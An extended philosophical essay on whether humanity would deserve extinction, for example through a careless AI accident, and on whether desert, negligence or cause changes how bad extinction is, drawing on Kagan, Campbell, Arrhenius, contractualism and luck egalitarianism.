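Svoboda also argues that badness doesn't even imply blame. Some philosophers think nobody is ever responsible for what they do, because a person's actions come from a character that earlier causes produced. Svoboda says that if this were true, genocide and humanity would still be morally bad, but we would deserve neither praise nor blame. On his view, the misanthropic verdict could be true even if nobody deserved punishment.

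Svoboda thinks it is reasonable to look forward to a universe without humans and their misdeeds, but he rejects hoping that people die off. He says nobody should celebrate the process, especially if it involves injustice. Critics may doubt that anyone can hope for the result without hoping for some way of reaching it. He replies that hoping for something doesn't commit a person to bringing it about. With some care, people can look forward to an inheritance without wishing their grandmother dead.

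Halwani shows that the verdict can also support the claim that humanity deserves help rather than extinction. He thinks misanthropes have the same choice as a teacher whose student keeps failing, who may condemn the student for not trying or conclude that she needs help. He once saw a woman kick a pigeon out of her way on the sidewalk and swear at a bystander who objected. A condemning observer sees a corrupt character, while a sympathetic one sees a troubled character, shaped largely by things outside the woman's control, and may think that she and the rest of humanity deserve help. Halwani accepts that some acts are too horrendous for sympathy, and the worst practices on factory farms may be among them.

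A defender of deserved extinction could drop the premise about badness and appeal to the principle of an eye for an eye. People are driving other species extinct, so their own extinction would match the crime. May's congress of animals seems to reason this way when it condemns humans to the fate they are imposing on others. This is probably the best argument for step 4, but it doesn't fit factory farming. Chickens are in no danger of extinction, and they are wronged by how they are made to live and die, so a matching penalty would be for humans to live in cages.

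It also poorly matches the people who killed off other species. In 1844, Icelandic fishermen killed the last known breeding pair of great auks, a large flightless seabird. Under this rule, their crime would be a reason to end the human species, including Jain monks who sweep the ground to avoid stepping on insects. This is again collective punishment, with the same problems as in the case of Sodom.

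### What the animals are owed

Norlock takes from Card the idea that we should attend to the victims of evils before asking about the characters of the people responsible. More than twenty billion chickens are alive at any moment, many of them in closed sheds that depend on electric fans. If every human died tonight, the fans would stop when the power failed, and most of the birds in those sheds would die of heat or thirst within days. Human extinction would end factory farming, but it is hard to see it as justice for the chickens.

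Victims of a wrong usually have a claim to have it stopped and to have the wrongdoer repair the damage. Both require people to open the sheds, look after the animals and restore the forests. In Delight Springs' *Should We Go Extinct?* (2026), a blogger responding to May's book wonders whether self-inflicted extinction would be "an awful abrogation of responsibility", and Kidd raises the same thought in his review. Repair is sometimes possible. Only 22 California condors were left in 1982, and after decades of captive breeding there are more than 500.

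Kidd also sees the weakness in this reply, which is that humans have been much keener to cause damage than to repair it. A violent husband who insists on staying with his family to make amends may do them more good by leaving. If humanity is like that husband, animals would be better off without us. But whether we are like him depends on what people are likely to do next, and the benefit to animals would be a reason for us to leave even if nobody deserved to suffer. The duty to repair is also a weaker objection to gradual extinction through childlessness, since people could spend the last century closing farms and replanting land. It is the strongest objection to sudden extinction, which is what people have in mind when they talk about being wiped out by their own AI.

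### A knowing wrong and a fatal accident

The owner of a factory farm knows that the animals will suffer. If the Model Penal Code's grades of fault applied to harming animals, the owner would be acting knowingly, which is more serious than acting recklessly. Shoppers who have seen film of the farms also take part knowingly, though each contributes very little. The harm continues every day, and the people responsible keep choosing not to stop. By contrast, an AI developer who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster is at worst reckless, and a fatal accident would happen only once.

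Even if factory farming makes humanity seriously guilty, extinction through an AI accident would not be a punishment for it. Suppose a man gets away with murder and dies twenty years later because he fell asleep while smoking in bed. He didn't die *for* the murder, even if his neighbors say that he got what he deserved. His carelessness with the cigarette didn't make him any guiltier of the murder, and an equally careless man who had never hurt anyone would have died in the same way.

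The neighbors could answer that a person can get what he deserves by chance, without anyone punishing him. If the same is true of humanity, the carelessness no longer matters. If humans deserved extinction for what they do to animals, they would deserve it just as much if they were killed by an asteroid or by a new virus that was nobody's fault. But a person who says "we'd deserve it" about AI means we would deserve it for building the AI, and factory farming doesn't support that claim.

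An AI accident that caused human extinction might also kill the animals humans have harmed. Yudkowsky expects a superhuman AI built under present conditions to kill all biological life on Earth.

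## Hitler's cold: whether deserved suffering makes an outcome better

Step 5 of the desert argument is that if some people deserved to die for their part in a disaster, their deaths would be less bad than if they were innocent. The philosopher Larry Temkin uses a thought experiment to show why people might believe something like this. Adolf Hitler is in an afterlife full of pleasure, achievement and respect, and feels no remorse. One day he catches a cold, which makes him suffer a little and spoils some of his plans. Temkin's reaction is "Hooray for the cold!", according to *Axiological Retributivism and the Desert Neutrality Paradox* (Campbell 2022).

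If nobody else ever learns about the cold, it comforts no victims and deters no dictators. Anyone who is still glad about it seems to think that Hitler's suffering makes the outcome better in itself. This is the intuition behind axiological retributivism, where "axiological" means concerned with the value of outcomes. A person could share this intuition and also think that nobody has the right to give Hitler a cold.

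The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman describes a similar comparison between two worlds that differ only in whether Hitler lives happily after his crimes or suffers for them. Retributivists expect people to prefer the world where he suffers.

Someone can have both reactions without thinking that suffering is ever good, because in each case the alternative is a happy Hitler, and she may object only to his having so much more than he deserves. A stricter test would be to imagine Hitler in a plain room, neither happy nor unhappy, and then give him a toothache. Some people who cheered for the cold would also cheer for the toothache, but others would feel that he had already lost enough.

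A cold also isn't a punishment. Campbell allows that some retributivists may think Hitler gets what he deserves only if people make him suffer on purpose. These retributivists would have no reason to think better of an accidental extinction. The desert argument needs something like the opposite view, which Feit and Kershnar take in *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*. If a criminal escapes the police and a car accident then cripples him, they consider this as good in itself as the same amount of suffering through a reliable legal process.

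### Kagan's desert graph

Hitler deserves to suffer more than a cold, but presumably even he could suffer more than he deserves. Kagan (2005) graphs this idea in *The Geometry of Desert*. The horizontal axis is a person's wellbeing, with lives worse than nothing to the left of zero. The vertical axis is how good or bad it is, considering desert alone, that the person has that much wellbeing. Each person's line is shaped like a mountain. It peaks at the level of wellbeing the person perfectly deserves and slopes down on both sides, because getting more or less than one deserves is worse than getting exactly that.

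A saint's peak is far to the right, while Hitler's is to the left of zero. His blissful afterlife puts him far down the right-hand slope, so the cold moves him slightly back up. Kagan points out that if the line had no peak and kept rising to the left, it would have the absurd implication that more suffering for Hitler would always make the outcome better, without limit.

The height of the peak is open to dispute. If it is above zero, getting what one deserves is positively good. Kagan also considers a "sea level" view, on which every peak is exactly at zero, so getting what one deserves removes something bad but adds nothing good.

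People also disagree about whether it is worse for a vicious person to suffer too much or too little. Kagan thinks too little is worse. Hurka (2014), in a review titled *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan*, replies that many people consider it more unjust to punish even a bad person too much than too little. This matters because extinction would punish too much anyone who deserves a penalty milder than death.

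Kagan also gives an example of negligence, in which a factory explosion injures two workers, Amos and Boris, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If Boris caused the explosion by forgetting to turn off a sparking mechanism, most people would give the dose to Amos. Boris's fault sends him "to the back of the line". But if there were two doses, it would be better to give Boris one as well. Kagan raises the possibility of leaving Boris in pain only when he changes the story so that Boris was trying to injure Amos, and says that even then not every retributivist would accept it. People he calls moderates would never accept it, because they think nobody deserves to suffer, however vicious.

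So ordinary negligence might move a person's peak somewhat to the left, but only something much worse would move it below zero. Boris's place in the line would matter if rescuers could save only half of humanity from an AI, but it matters less if the AI kills everyone, because then nobody would be saved ahead of him.

### Adding desert to wellbeing

Kagan's graph leaves out the ordinary value of a person's wellbeing, so we can't use it alone to work out how bad a death is. Fred Feldman's desert-adjusted utilitarianism counts both wellbeing and desert. Like classical utilitarianism, it adds up everyone's pleasure and subtracts their pain, but it first adjusts each person's pleasure and pain for what that person deserves. In an example that Feit and Kershnar quote, someone who deserves 10 units of pleasure and receives 10 adds 20 to the value of the world.

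Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, finds an inconsistency in Feldman's account. Feldman holds that pleasure is more valuable when it is deserved, so if someone deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets one, that unit should be worth more than one. But Feldman values that person's life at −49, because it is so much worse than they deserve. Following Ingmar Persson, Arrhenius concludes that Feldman has conflated the idea that a deserving person's pleasure counts for more with the idea that it matters how closely what people get fits what they deserve.

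Arrhenius keeps the idea about fit and makes it a separate quantity:

value of a life = p + desert value

Here p is the person's wellbeing (Arrhenius speaks of pleasure and pain). The desert value depends on p and on d, the level the person deserves. It is highest when p equals d and falls as p moves away from d in either direction. Feldman's −49 is then the sum of 1 for the pleasure and −50 for the poor fit.

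Keeping the two quantities apart changes how we evaluate deserved pain. In *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic*, Thomas Hurka holds that when a vicious person suffers, the vice and the pain are both bad, but it is good that they occur in the same life. Hurka can therefore welcome Hitler's cold and still regret the pain it causes him. In a passage that Arrhenius quotes, Hurka objects that on Feldman's view the right response to deserved punishment would be "pure and simple pleasure". Arrhenius does not think this objection is decisive, because Feldman could answer that the pain is still bad for the person who feels it.

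Other philosophers doubt that wrongdoing combined with deserved suffering is ever good overall. G. E. Moore wrote in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that wickedness together with pain may be less bad than wickedness alone, but he saw no reason to think the combination was ever positively good. Hanna (2012), in *Two Claims About Desert*, gives an example closer to extinction through carelessness. Johnny, a student who has had a couple of drinks, jumps off a fraternity house roof with a bedsheet for a parachute and breaks his ankle. Hanna thinks Johnny deserved his injury and that it is still bad, though less bad than Jenny's broken ankle, which was not her fault.

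This is enough for step 5. But Johnny broke only his own ankle. An AI disaster would be more like Johnny landing on Jenny, because it would also hurt people who didn't cause it.

### A worked example

A simple version of Arrhenius's formula shows how much difference desert could make. The numbers here are purely illustrative:

value = p + (c − |p − d|)

The expression |p − d| is the gap between what a person gets and what they deserve, regardless of which is larger. The constant c is the desert value of getting exactly what one deserves, which is the height of the peak on Kagan's graph. Let p be 40 if a person lives on, and 0 if they die painlessly now.

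| | Value if they live | Value if they die | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, ignoring desert | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Innocent person, d = 40 | c + 40 | c − 40 | 80 |
| Culpable person, d = −10 | c − 10 | c − 10 | 0 |

When the innocent person dies, the world loses 40 units of value from her lost wellbeing and another 40 because she gets so much less than she deserves. When the culpable person dies, the world also loses 40 units from his lost wellbeing, but he ends up with 10 units more than he deserves instead of 50. This closer match between what he gets and what he deserves exactly cancels the loss.

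Anyone who considers what guilty people deserve when judging how bad their deaths are has to do the same for innocent people, and this doubles the loss when innocent people die.

If all 8 billion people are innocent, extinction is a loss of 640 billion units, compared with 320 billion if we ignore desert. If 10,000 people in the AI race are as culpable as the man in the table, the loss falls by 800,000 units, to 639.9992 billion. If 260 million people were that culpable, which is ten thousand times the staff of the three big laboratories, the loss would still be about 619 billion. Counting desert makes extinction less bad than ignoring it only if more than half of humanity deserve a life worth nothing or less.

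### How the result depends on the assumptions

The threshold of one half depends on other assumptions, but not on how much weight desert gets compared with wellbeing, because giving desert more weight makes innocent deaths worse by as much as it makes culpable deaths less bad.

| Assumption | Loss per innocent death | Loss per culpable death | Share of humanity that must be culpable |
|---|---|---|---|
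| Original formula | 80 | 0 | Over 50% |
| Desert has half the weight | 60 | 20 | Over 50% |
| Desert has twice the weight | 120 | −40 (a gain) | Over 50% |
| Undeserved harm has twice the weight, deserved harm does not | 120 | 0 | Over 67% |
| Large gaps matter disproportionately | 80 | −20 (a gain) | Over 40% |
| Innocent people deserve 30, not 40 | 60 | 0 | Over 33% |

Hurka gives a reason to raise the threshold. In his theory, the evil of harming an innocent person is always greater, in terms of desert, than the good of inflicting the same harm on someone who deserves it. He uses this to explain why courts should care more about sparing the innocent than about catching all the guilty.

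Arrhenius and Kagan give a reason to lower it. Both think a unit of wellbeing matters more the further a person is from what they deserve, so the sides of the mountain should curve. The row about large gaps replaces |p − d| with the square of the gap divided by 40. The culpable man's death then improves the outcome, because such a large gap counts heavily while he lives. Arrhenius also objects that the original formula makes it equally good to give one more unit to someone who deserves 2 and has 1 or to someone who deserves 100 and has 99. Arrhenius would give it to the person who has only half of what they deserve.

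Feit and Kershnar assume that only morally responsible agents have moral desert. If so, a baby has no value of d at all, and her death is a loss of 40 units, the figure that ignores desert. Setting d at zero would be a mistake, because the formula would then give a loss of zero. If we treat all two billion people under 15 this way, at least three billion of the other six billion would have to be culpable before the total loss fell to 320 billion units.

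The example also favours the desert argument by assuming that culpable people deserve −10. When d is between 0 and 40, the loss from each death is 2 × d. Suppose everyone on Earth has been a bit careless and deserves 35 instead of 40. Each death is then a loss of 70 units, still far more than the 40 lost if we ignore desert. The total loss from extinction would fall below 320 billion only if everyone deserved less than 20, half of the wellbeing they would have had.

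The calculation that best suits negligence comes before the mountains in Kagan's lecture. He gives each person a "culpability multiplier", which counts an innocent person's wellbeing in full and multiplies Boris's by 0.8 if he is slightly culpable. An innocent death is then a loss of 40 units, and Boris's is a loss of 32. Any fault, however slight, makes extinction a little less bad, and nobody has to deserve to suffer. If all 8 billion people were like Boris, the loss would fall from 320 billion units to 256 billion. If only 10,000 were like him, it would fall by 80,000 units, or one part in four million. Kagan moves on from multipliers because they can't represent the idea that a person deserves a particular level of wellbeing.

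### People who are never born

The example so far covers only people now alive, but a further-loss view may also count the 500 trillion future people of Carl Sagan's estimate. If each would have had 40 units of wellbeing, their absence is a loss of 20,000 trillion units, about 31,000 times the loss from the deaths of 8 billion innocent people. So even if everyone now alive were culpable enough for their deaths to count as no loss, the total loss would fall by about one part in 31,000.

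Desert can't reduce the loss of the future lives that extinction would prevent, because people who never exist have done nothing to deserve it. Suppose a murderer dies in prison before having any children. If it is a loss that his great-grandchildren will never live, his guilt doesn't make that loss smaller.

When an innocent person dies, desert doubles the loss because she has received less than she deserved. This doesn't apply to a person who never exists, since there is nobody who has received less than they deserved.

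Human extinction would also be a loss to people now alive. Many of them want grandchildren, or want their work to outlast them, and a defender of the desert argument could argue that the culpable deserve to lose these things. Even if they do, a man's disappointment at having no grandchildren is a different loss from the life his granddaughter would have had. The same distinction applies to a further-loss view based on art and science. Guilt might make it fitting that a composer never hears his symphony without making the symphony any worse.

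The constant c cancelled out in the worked example because the same people existed in both outcomes, whether they lived or died, but it doesn't cancel out when the number of people changes. If c is 10, every person who gets exactly what they deserve adds 10 units of value on top of their welfare. This seems harmless for a good person with a good life. But a wicked person who deserves −5 and gets −5 would then have a total value of +5, so the world would be better for containing him and his suffering.

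Feldman hoped that adjusting for desert would solve some of the puzzles about populations of different sizes. Arrhenius (2003), in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics*, concluded that the adjustment was not a convincing solution. Campbell argues that the problem applies to axiological retributivism in general.

### The desert-neutrality paradox

Campbell compares three outcomes, looking only at their value in terms of desert:

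- **No Hitler.** Hitler never exists.
- **Half-punished Hitler.** Hitler exists and suffers a good deal, but less than he deserves. His suffering is at the level where his line on Kagan's graph crosses zero, so his existence is neither good nor bad in terms of desert.
- **Fully punished Hitler.** Hitler exists and suffers exactly as much as he deserves.

The world without Hitler contains other crimes just as bad as his, so that the only relevant differences between the two worlds are whether he exists and how much he suffers.

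An axiological retributivist thinks it is good when Hitler gets exactly what he deserves. It seems to follow that a world with a fully punished Hitler is better than a world with no Hitler. Campbell finds this very hard to believe, even when trying to think as a retributivist. Suppose a machine could copy Hitler as he was near the end of his life, just as evil and just as proud of the original's crimes, and we gave the copy precisely the suffering it deserved. Campbell thinks this would not improve the world in any respect, and that a theory implying otherwise is "unpalatably sadistic".

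But retributivists have no obvious reason to say that adding the fully punished Hitler makes things worse in terms of desert, since he is getting what he deserves. So they should say that adding him makes things neither better nor worse. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", a contradiction follows:

1. Half-punished Hitler is as good as no Hitler, because his existence has zero desert value.
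2. Fully punished Hitler is also as good as no Hitler, because adding him makes things neither better nor worse.
3. So fully punished Hitler is only as good as half-punished Hitler.
4. But retributivists believe that fully punished Hitler is better than half-punished Hitler, because he is closer to what he deserves.

The argument is modeled on one by the philosopher John Broome about the common view that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. If Alice exists, it is surely better for her to be very happy than fairly happy, so the two worlds can't both be exactly as good as a world without her.

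### Ways out

A retributivist could accept that the additional Hitler makes the world better, rather than being neutral. This is consistent, but if they also think we should always bring about the best outcome, they might have a duty to build the copying machine.

Another option is to say that the worlds with and without Hitler are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Mozart and Debussy may be incommensurate as composers. If a slightly better Debussy would still be neither better nor worse than Mozart, then two things can each be incommensurate with a third even though one of them is better than the other. That would block the inference to line 3. Campbell objects that this is ad hoc. We find it hard to rank Mozart and Debussy because they have different strengths, but adding Hitler to a world involves no such trade-off.

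Incommensurateness has a stranger result when there is a second wrongdoer:

| Outcome | Stalin | Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| B | Suffers exactly what he deserves | Never exists |
| C | Suffers exactly what he deserves | Suffers too little |
| D | Suffers slightly too little | Suffers exactly what he deserves |
| E | Suffers slightly too little | Never exists |

Suppose that the difference in Hitler's punishment matters more than the difference in Stalin's, so D is better than C. D differs from B in two ways: Stalin's punishment is worse, and Hitler has been added, which is supposed to be neutral. So D should be worse than B. Since C is worse than D, C would then be worse than B too. But C is B with Hitler added, so it can't be worse than B if adding him is neutral. The retributivist therefore has to say that D is not worse than B, and so that a neutral addition has made up for a bad change.

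A more natural idea is that deserved suffering is good only if the wrongdoer exists. A fire extinguisher is useful if there is a fire, but nobody would start a fire to make it useful. The outcomes in the table are a problem for this view too. On this view, D is as good as E, because they differ only in whether Hitler exists. C is better than E, because Stalin gets exactly what he deserves in C, and Hitler's existence makes no difference. But D is better than C, so D must also be better than E, which contradicts the claim that they are equally good.

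These arguments all assume that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Temkin has questioned this principle, though he admits that giving it up is hard to accept. Without it, each of three options could be worse than one of the others, so a person who must never choose an option worse than an available alternative could not choose any of them.

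Broome's paradox can't justify rejecting all views about which populations are better, because that would leave us with nothing to say about many important choices. Rejecting axiological retributivism, the idea that deserved suffering is good, is much less drastic. Campbell suggests that this would be a reasonable response, though perhaps not the only one.

### Replies for the retributivist

Hurka's way of counting offers one reply. If vice and pain are both bad, then creating a punished copy of Hitler adds two bad things to the world along with one good one. Suppose the copy's vice counts for −30, its pain for −10, and the fit between them for +15. Punishing a Hitler who already exists then makes the world better by 5, but creating and punishing a copy makes it worse by 25, so nobody should build the machine. Campbell asks readers to set these other evils aside and think only about desert,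 but it is hard to be sure that anyone's intuitions about a copy of Hitler are about desert alone. A retributivist can accept that the copy is an improvement in terms of desert and deny that this is sadistic. Campbell would answer that it isn't an improvement in *any* respect.

Feit and Kershnar avoid the sadistic conclusion differently. Their graph combines wellbeing and desert in a single line, and for anyone who deserves to suffer, the whole line is below zero. It still peaks where he gets exactly what he deserves. So it is better for Hitler to suffer as he deserves than to be happy, but it would be better still if he had never existed. They think a world with no value at all would be better than a world containing only such people, which is plausible. The drawback is that deserved suffering never makes anyone's existence good, while Campbell considers it central to retributivism that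 deserved suffering is positively good.

Campbell offers retributivists a fallback that also gives up this commitment. On Kagan's sea level view, a wrongdoer who gets exactly what he deserves makes the outcome neither better nor worse in terms of desert, and one who gets more or less makes it worse. Adding a fully punished Hitler is then neutral and adding a half-punished one is bad, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

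In the worked example, the sea level view amounts to setting c to zero. The losses for people now alive stay the same, because c cancels out of each. Someone can therefore accept Campbell's whole argument, give up the belief that deserved suffering is good, and still hold that a culpable person's death is less bad than an innocent person's.

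## Asteroid, careless accident or childlessness: whether the cause changes how bad extinction is

Even if desert hardly changes how bad extinction would be, its cause might matter in some other way. Comparing three endings helps to find out:

- **Asteroid.** An asteroid that nobody could have deflected kills all eight billion people in one night.
- **Accident.** An AI company skips its safety tests and loses control of a new system, which kills all eight billion people in one night. The system then breaks down, so nothing replaces humanity.
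- **Childlessness.** Everybody freely decides not to have children. Nobody dies early, and the last person dies of old age about a century later.

If the victims of the asteroid and the accident suffer the same fear and pain, the two extinctions differ only in what killed people and whether anyone could have prevented it, so anyone who thinks one is worse must base that judgment on one of those differences.

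### Early deaths and lost futures

The losses below leave out desert and use the earlier figures of 40 units of wellbeing for each person now alive and for each of Carl Sagan's 500 trillion future people.

| Loss in units of wellbeing | Asteroid | Accident | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early deaths | 320 billion | 320 billion | 0 |
| From people who are never born | 20,000 trillion | 20,000 trillion | 20,000 trillion |

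Equivalence theorists count only early deaths and suffering, so for them the asteroid and the accident are equally bad, and childlessness need not be bad at all. Carelessness can still matter to them if it changes how much people suffer, but the careless accident could involve more suffering or less. People who learned that a company had skipped its tests might spend their last hours in rage as well as fear. But astronomers might see an asteroid coming ten years ahead, and ten years of dread would be much worse than a few hours of rage. An equivalence theorist who agreed with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies would find nothing bad about an accident that killed everyone instantly in their sleep, though few people would go that far.

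Childlessness could cause suffering too. When the youngest person alive is eighty, hardly anyone will be fit to run hospitals or harvest crops. For this reason, Benatar suggests that people might be justified in having some children, so that the population shrinks in stages.

A further-loss theorist who counts future lives adds the two rows together. The second row is so large that, on this view, childlessness is only about one part in 62,500 less bad than the asteroid. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted this kind of result. He did not object to one person's celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be, from a utilitarian point of view, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Further-loss theorists who care more about science and art reach a similar result, since all three endings leave nobody to do physics or play music. Pro-extinctionists see the same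 benefit in all three, and most would choose childlessness because it kills nobody.

So people in all three families can rank childlessness differently from the asteroid, but none of them has a reason to rank the accident differently. This may partly come from how Torres drew up the families. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply to Torres, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres never explains why these positions are the main ones. The objection has some force here, because Torres's scheme leaves out the view that the *cause* matters in itself. Someone in any of the families could hold that view and judge extinction better or worse because carelessness caused it.

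Vilaça also objects that Torres relies on imagined AIs. If the details of the process matter as much as equivalence theorists believe, a verdict on one imagined AI doesn't carry over to others. The accident described above has the same limitation. It causes exactly as much pain as the asteroid only by stipulation, and a real accident could cause far more or far less.

### Whether anyone could object

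Contractualists approach extinction by asking whether somebody acted wrongly. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Finneron-Burns applies this test to four common objections to extinction: that it would prevent millions of people from being born, that it would end rational life and civilization, that it would bring pain or death to people now alive, and that it would traumatize them. She thinks a contractualist can count only the pain, the deaths and the trauma. People who never exist can't object to anything, and the end of civilization matters to a contractualist only for its effects on particular people.

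Extinction by an unavoidable asteroid can't be wrong, because nobody's conduct causes it. Suppose an observatory photographed the asteroid in time for a rocket to deflect it, but the astronomers forgot to look at the picture. Everyone on Earth could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this carelessness, since checking the picture would have taken a few minutes.

The accident is wrong for the same reason. A nurse whom the AI kills could reject a principle that allowed companies to skip safety tests when billions of lives are at stake. But she couldn't reasonably reject every principle that lets people put others at risk, because that would rule out ambulances. Care therefore matters a great deal to contractualists, since it often determines whether people must accept a risk or can refuse it. Contractualists disagree about how to measure the nurse's complaint. Some weigh it by her chance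 of dying at the time of the company's decision, and others by what actually happens to her. If the chance was one in a million and the AI might have cured her cancer, she may have no complaint on the first measure and a very strong one on the second.

Childlessness seems to wrong nobody, as long as it is freely chosen. A woman whose neighbors bully her out of having a baby could object. So could a six-year-old who had no part in the decision and will be among the last people alive, unless the adults arrange for somebody or something to look after her when she is old.

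This verdict depends on ignoring the people who would otherwise have been born. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue against Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who both assume that people can't be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek think that neither philosopher's moral theory requires this assumption. If possible people do have such claims, trillions of them could object to childlessness, and it might be a serious wrong even if every living person chose it. But then a possible third child might also have a claim against a couple who stopped at two. Perhaps the parents' reasons would usually outweigh that claim, but many people will doubt that it exists.

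Under contractualism, negligence clearly matters in one sense, because the careless company did wrong and the asteroid didn't. That doesn't mean the company's victims lost more than the asteroid's.

### Why carelessness might make extinction worse

Some philosophers think wrongdoing can make an outcome worse. Amartya Sen argued in 1982 that when we judge how good a state of affairs is, we should count rights violations among the bad things in it. On this view, the accident is worse than the asteroid because it violates the rights of the eight billion people it kills.

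Suppose a lifeguard sees two strangers drowning and can save only one. One slipped on wet rock, and the other fell through a railing that the town council had forgotten to repair. If carelessness made a death worse, the lifeguard would have some reason to choose the person who fell through the railing. Most people would think she should swim to whoever is easier to reach.

A person who shares Sen's view may reply that carelessness makes only a small difference, too small to notice when somebody is drowning. The false missile alarm of 1979 suggests how small. Hardly anyone thinks of it as a catastrophe, however complacent NORAD was, because nobody died. Even if carelessness is a graver wrong when it kills, the deaths would have been most of what made a nuclear war terrible.

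Another argument concerns what the living owe the dead. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Masons began cathedrals they knew they would never see finished, and soldiers died so that their grandchildren could be free. A generation that lost all this because it didn't bother to run some tests would have let those people down badly, whereas an asteroid would destroy the same things without anyone being at fault.

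The idea that careless extinction would betray the dead explains well why such carelessness would be shameful. As an argument about how bad extinction is, it has an odd implication for extinction through childlessness, because people who choose to end a shared project let down its founders more deliberately than people who ruin it by accident. Anyone who thinks the accident is worse than the asteroid because it betrays the dead may have to say that childlessness is also worse than the asteroid in that respect, although it kills nobody.

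The third complaint is about waste. Humanity had no chance against the asteroid, but it could have survived the accident. People feel this kind of difference strongly in sport. Although both teams finish as runners-up, a team that loses a final to a last-minute own goal will dwell on it for years, while a team that loses to much stronger opponents soon gets over it.

David Velleman has argued that the order of events can affect how well a person's life goes. A life that climbs from misery to success may be better than one that falls from success to misery, even if the good and bad moments add up to the same amount. If the same is true of a species, then ending through a stupid mistake might make the whole of human history a worse story. But people will disagree about which story is worse. Many would find more meaning in *King Lear*, where the king's own mistakes help destroy him, than in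 a play where he dies by chance in the first act, and they might likewise think that extinction by asteroid makes the worse story.

The general reply to these arguments is that they concern what people did, not what happened as a result. Suppose one child dies of an untreatable illness, and another dies of a treatable one because a pharmacist misread the label. The second child's parents have someone to be angry with, and the pharmacist may feel guilty for the rest of his life. The parents and the pharmacist are right to see the two deaths differently, but both children have lost everything they would have lived for, and the second child's loss is no greater because a mistake caused it.

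People who aren't convinced by this reply can consider which of two programs they would fund if a government could afford only one. The first would reduce the chance that an asteroid kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, and the second would do the same for a careless accident. Someone who thinks that carelessness makes extinction worse should prefer to prevent the accident, while someone who thinks that self-inflicted harm counts for less should prefer to deflect the asteroid. If only the outcome matters, there seems to be no reason to favor either program.

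### The motorcyclist without a helmet

People often have less sympathy for someone who has brought a misfortune on himself. In a 1995 paper, the economist Marc Fleurbaey imagined a young man called Bert, who knows the risks but rides his motorcycle without a helmet and doesn't buy insurance. Bert crashes and will die without an expensive operation he can't afford.

Bert is a problem for luck egalitarians, who think inequality is unjust when it comes from bad luck but not when it comes from people's own choices. Ronald Dworkin, whose work inspired many of them, distinguished brute luck from option luck. A woman who goes blind from a hereditary disease has bad brute luck, while a man who loses his savings at roulette has bad option luck, because he could have chosen not to bet. If Bert's injury is bad option luck, other people don't seem to owe him the operation as a matter of justice.

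In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson describes an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. When the ambulance crew hear that he was at fault, they leave him to die at the side of the road. Anderson thinks that a theory of equality that permits this is badly mistaken, because it abandons people to any consequence of their own mistakes, however terrible.

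Shlomi Segall, a luck egalitarian, replies that justice isn't the only thing that matters, and that the crew should save the driver because people also have a duty to meet one another's basic needs. This is a reasonable defense of luck egalitarianism, but it doesn't support the claim that self-inflicted deaths are less *bad*. The driver's death may be less unjust than a careful driver's, but the crew should still hurry, because he is about to lose his life. If his carelessness made his death matter much less, they would have much less reason to save him.

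The difference between injustice and badness is even clearer in the case of extinction. Luck egalitarians object to some people being worse off than others. The asteroid creates little inequality because it kills everyone, although children lose more years than their grandparents do. A luck egalitarian might therefore see little injustice in the asteroid, but nobody would infer that it was only slightly bad. And because there is little injustice to begin with, carelessness could not remove much of it.

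Bert also differs from humanity because he both chose not to wear a helmet and got hurt. The company in the accident is more like a bus driver who neglects to check his brakes and goes off a cliff with fifty passengers. The driver may have a weaker claim on our sympathy, but the passengers' claim is as strong as if a landslide had hit the bus, and they also have a complaint against the driver.

Dworkin's account of option luck clarifies this difference. He thinks people can fairly be left with the results of a gamble partly because they could have declined it or insured against it. A schoolgirl in Lagos can't opt out of the risk created by a careless AI company, and she can't insure against extinction because nobody would be left to receive the payout, so from her point of view the accident is as much brute luck as the asteroid.

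The comparison with Bert fails because he was careless with his own life, whereas humanity doesn't make decisions or die as one person. Of the three endings, only childlessness has roughly the same people making the choice and living with the result. Even then, the argument barely applies, because nobody dies early and the people who are never born didn't choose anything.

### When people judge the same damage by its cause

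Psychologists have tested whether people think the same harm is worse when humans cause it. In *The judged seriousness of an environmental loss* (2005), Brown, Peterson and colleagues asked people to rate the seriousness of losses such as a herd of elk or a large stand of trees. They described the same losses as the result of illegal behavior, carelessness, economic and population growth, or a natural event. People considered the losses most serious when somebody had broken the law or been careless, only slightly less serious when growth was the cause, and much less serious when nature was. Brown, Nannini and colleagues (2002) had found a similar difference between human and natural causes.

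*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments in which people reacted more negatively to the same harm if humans had caused it. For instance, they reacted more negatively to a given number of dead birds if an oil spill had killed them than if a natural cause had.

People judge human deaths similarly. For *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* (2011), Rudski, Osei and colleagues gave 185 people, mostly students, ten pairs of equally severe misfortunes. One in each pair had a mainly natural cause and the other a mainly artificial one. Participants said which misfortune in each pair seemed worse and which seemed more unfair, or that there was no difference. These are the results for four of the pairs.

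| Harm | Natural or artificial cause | Natural worse / artificial worse | Natural more unfair / artificial more unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 elderly people die | Heat wave or carbon monoxide | 16 / 124 | 29 / 115 |
| A town has to evacuate | Volcano or power-plant accident | 16 / 111 | 55 / 78 |
| Severe sunburn | Beach or tanning bed | 25 / 70 | 85 / 27 |
| Lung cancer | Genes or smoking | 83 / 28 | 174 / 3 |

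Participants judged the artificial version worse in seven of the ten pairs. The pair in which 30 people die from either carbon monoxide or a heat wave is the closest match to the asteroid and the accident, because the number of deaths is fixed. Almost eight times as many people found the carbon monoxide worse as found the heat wave worse.

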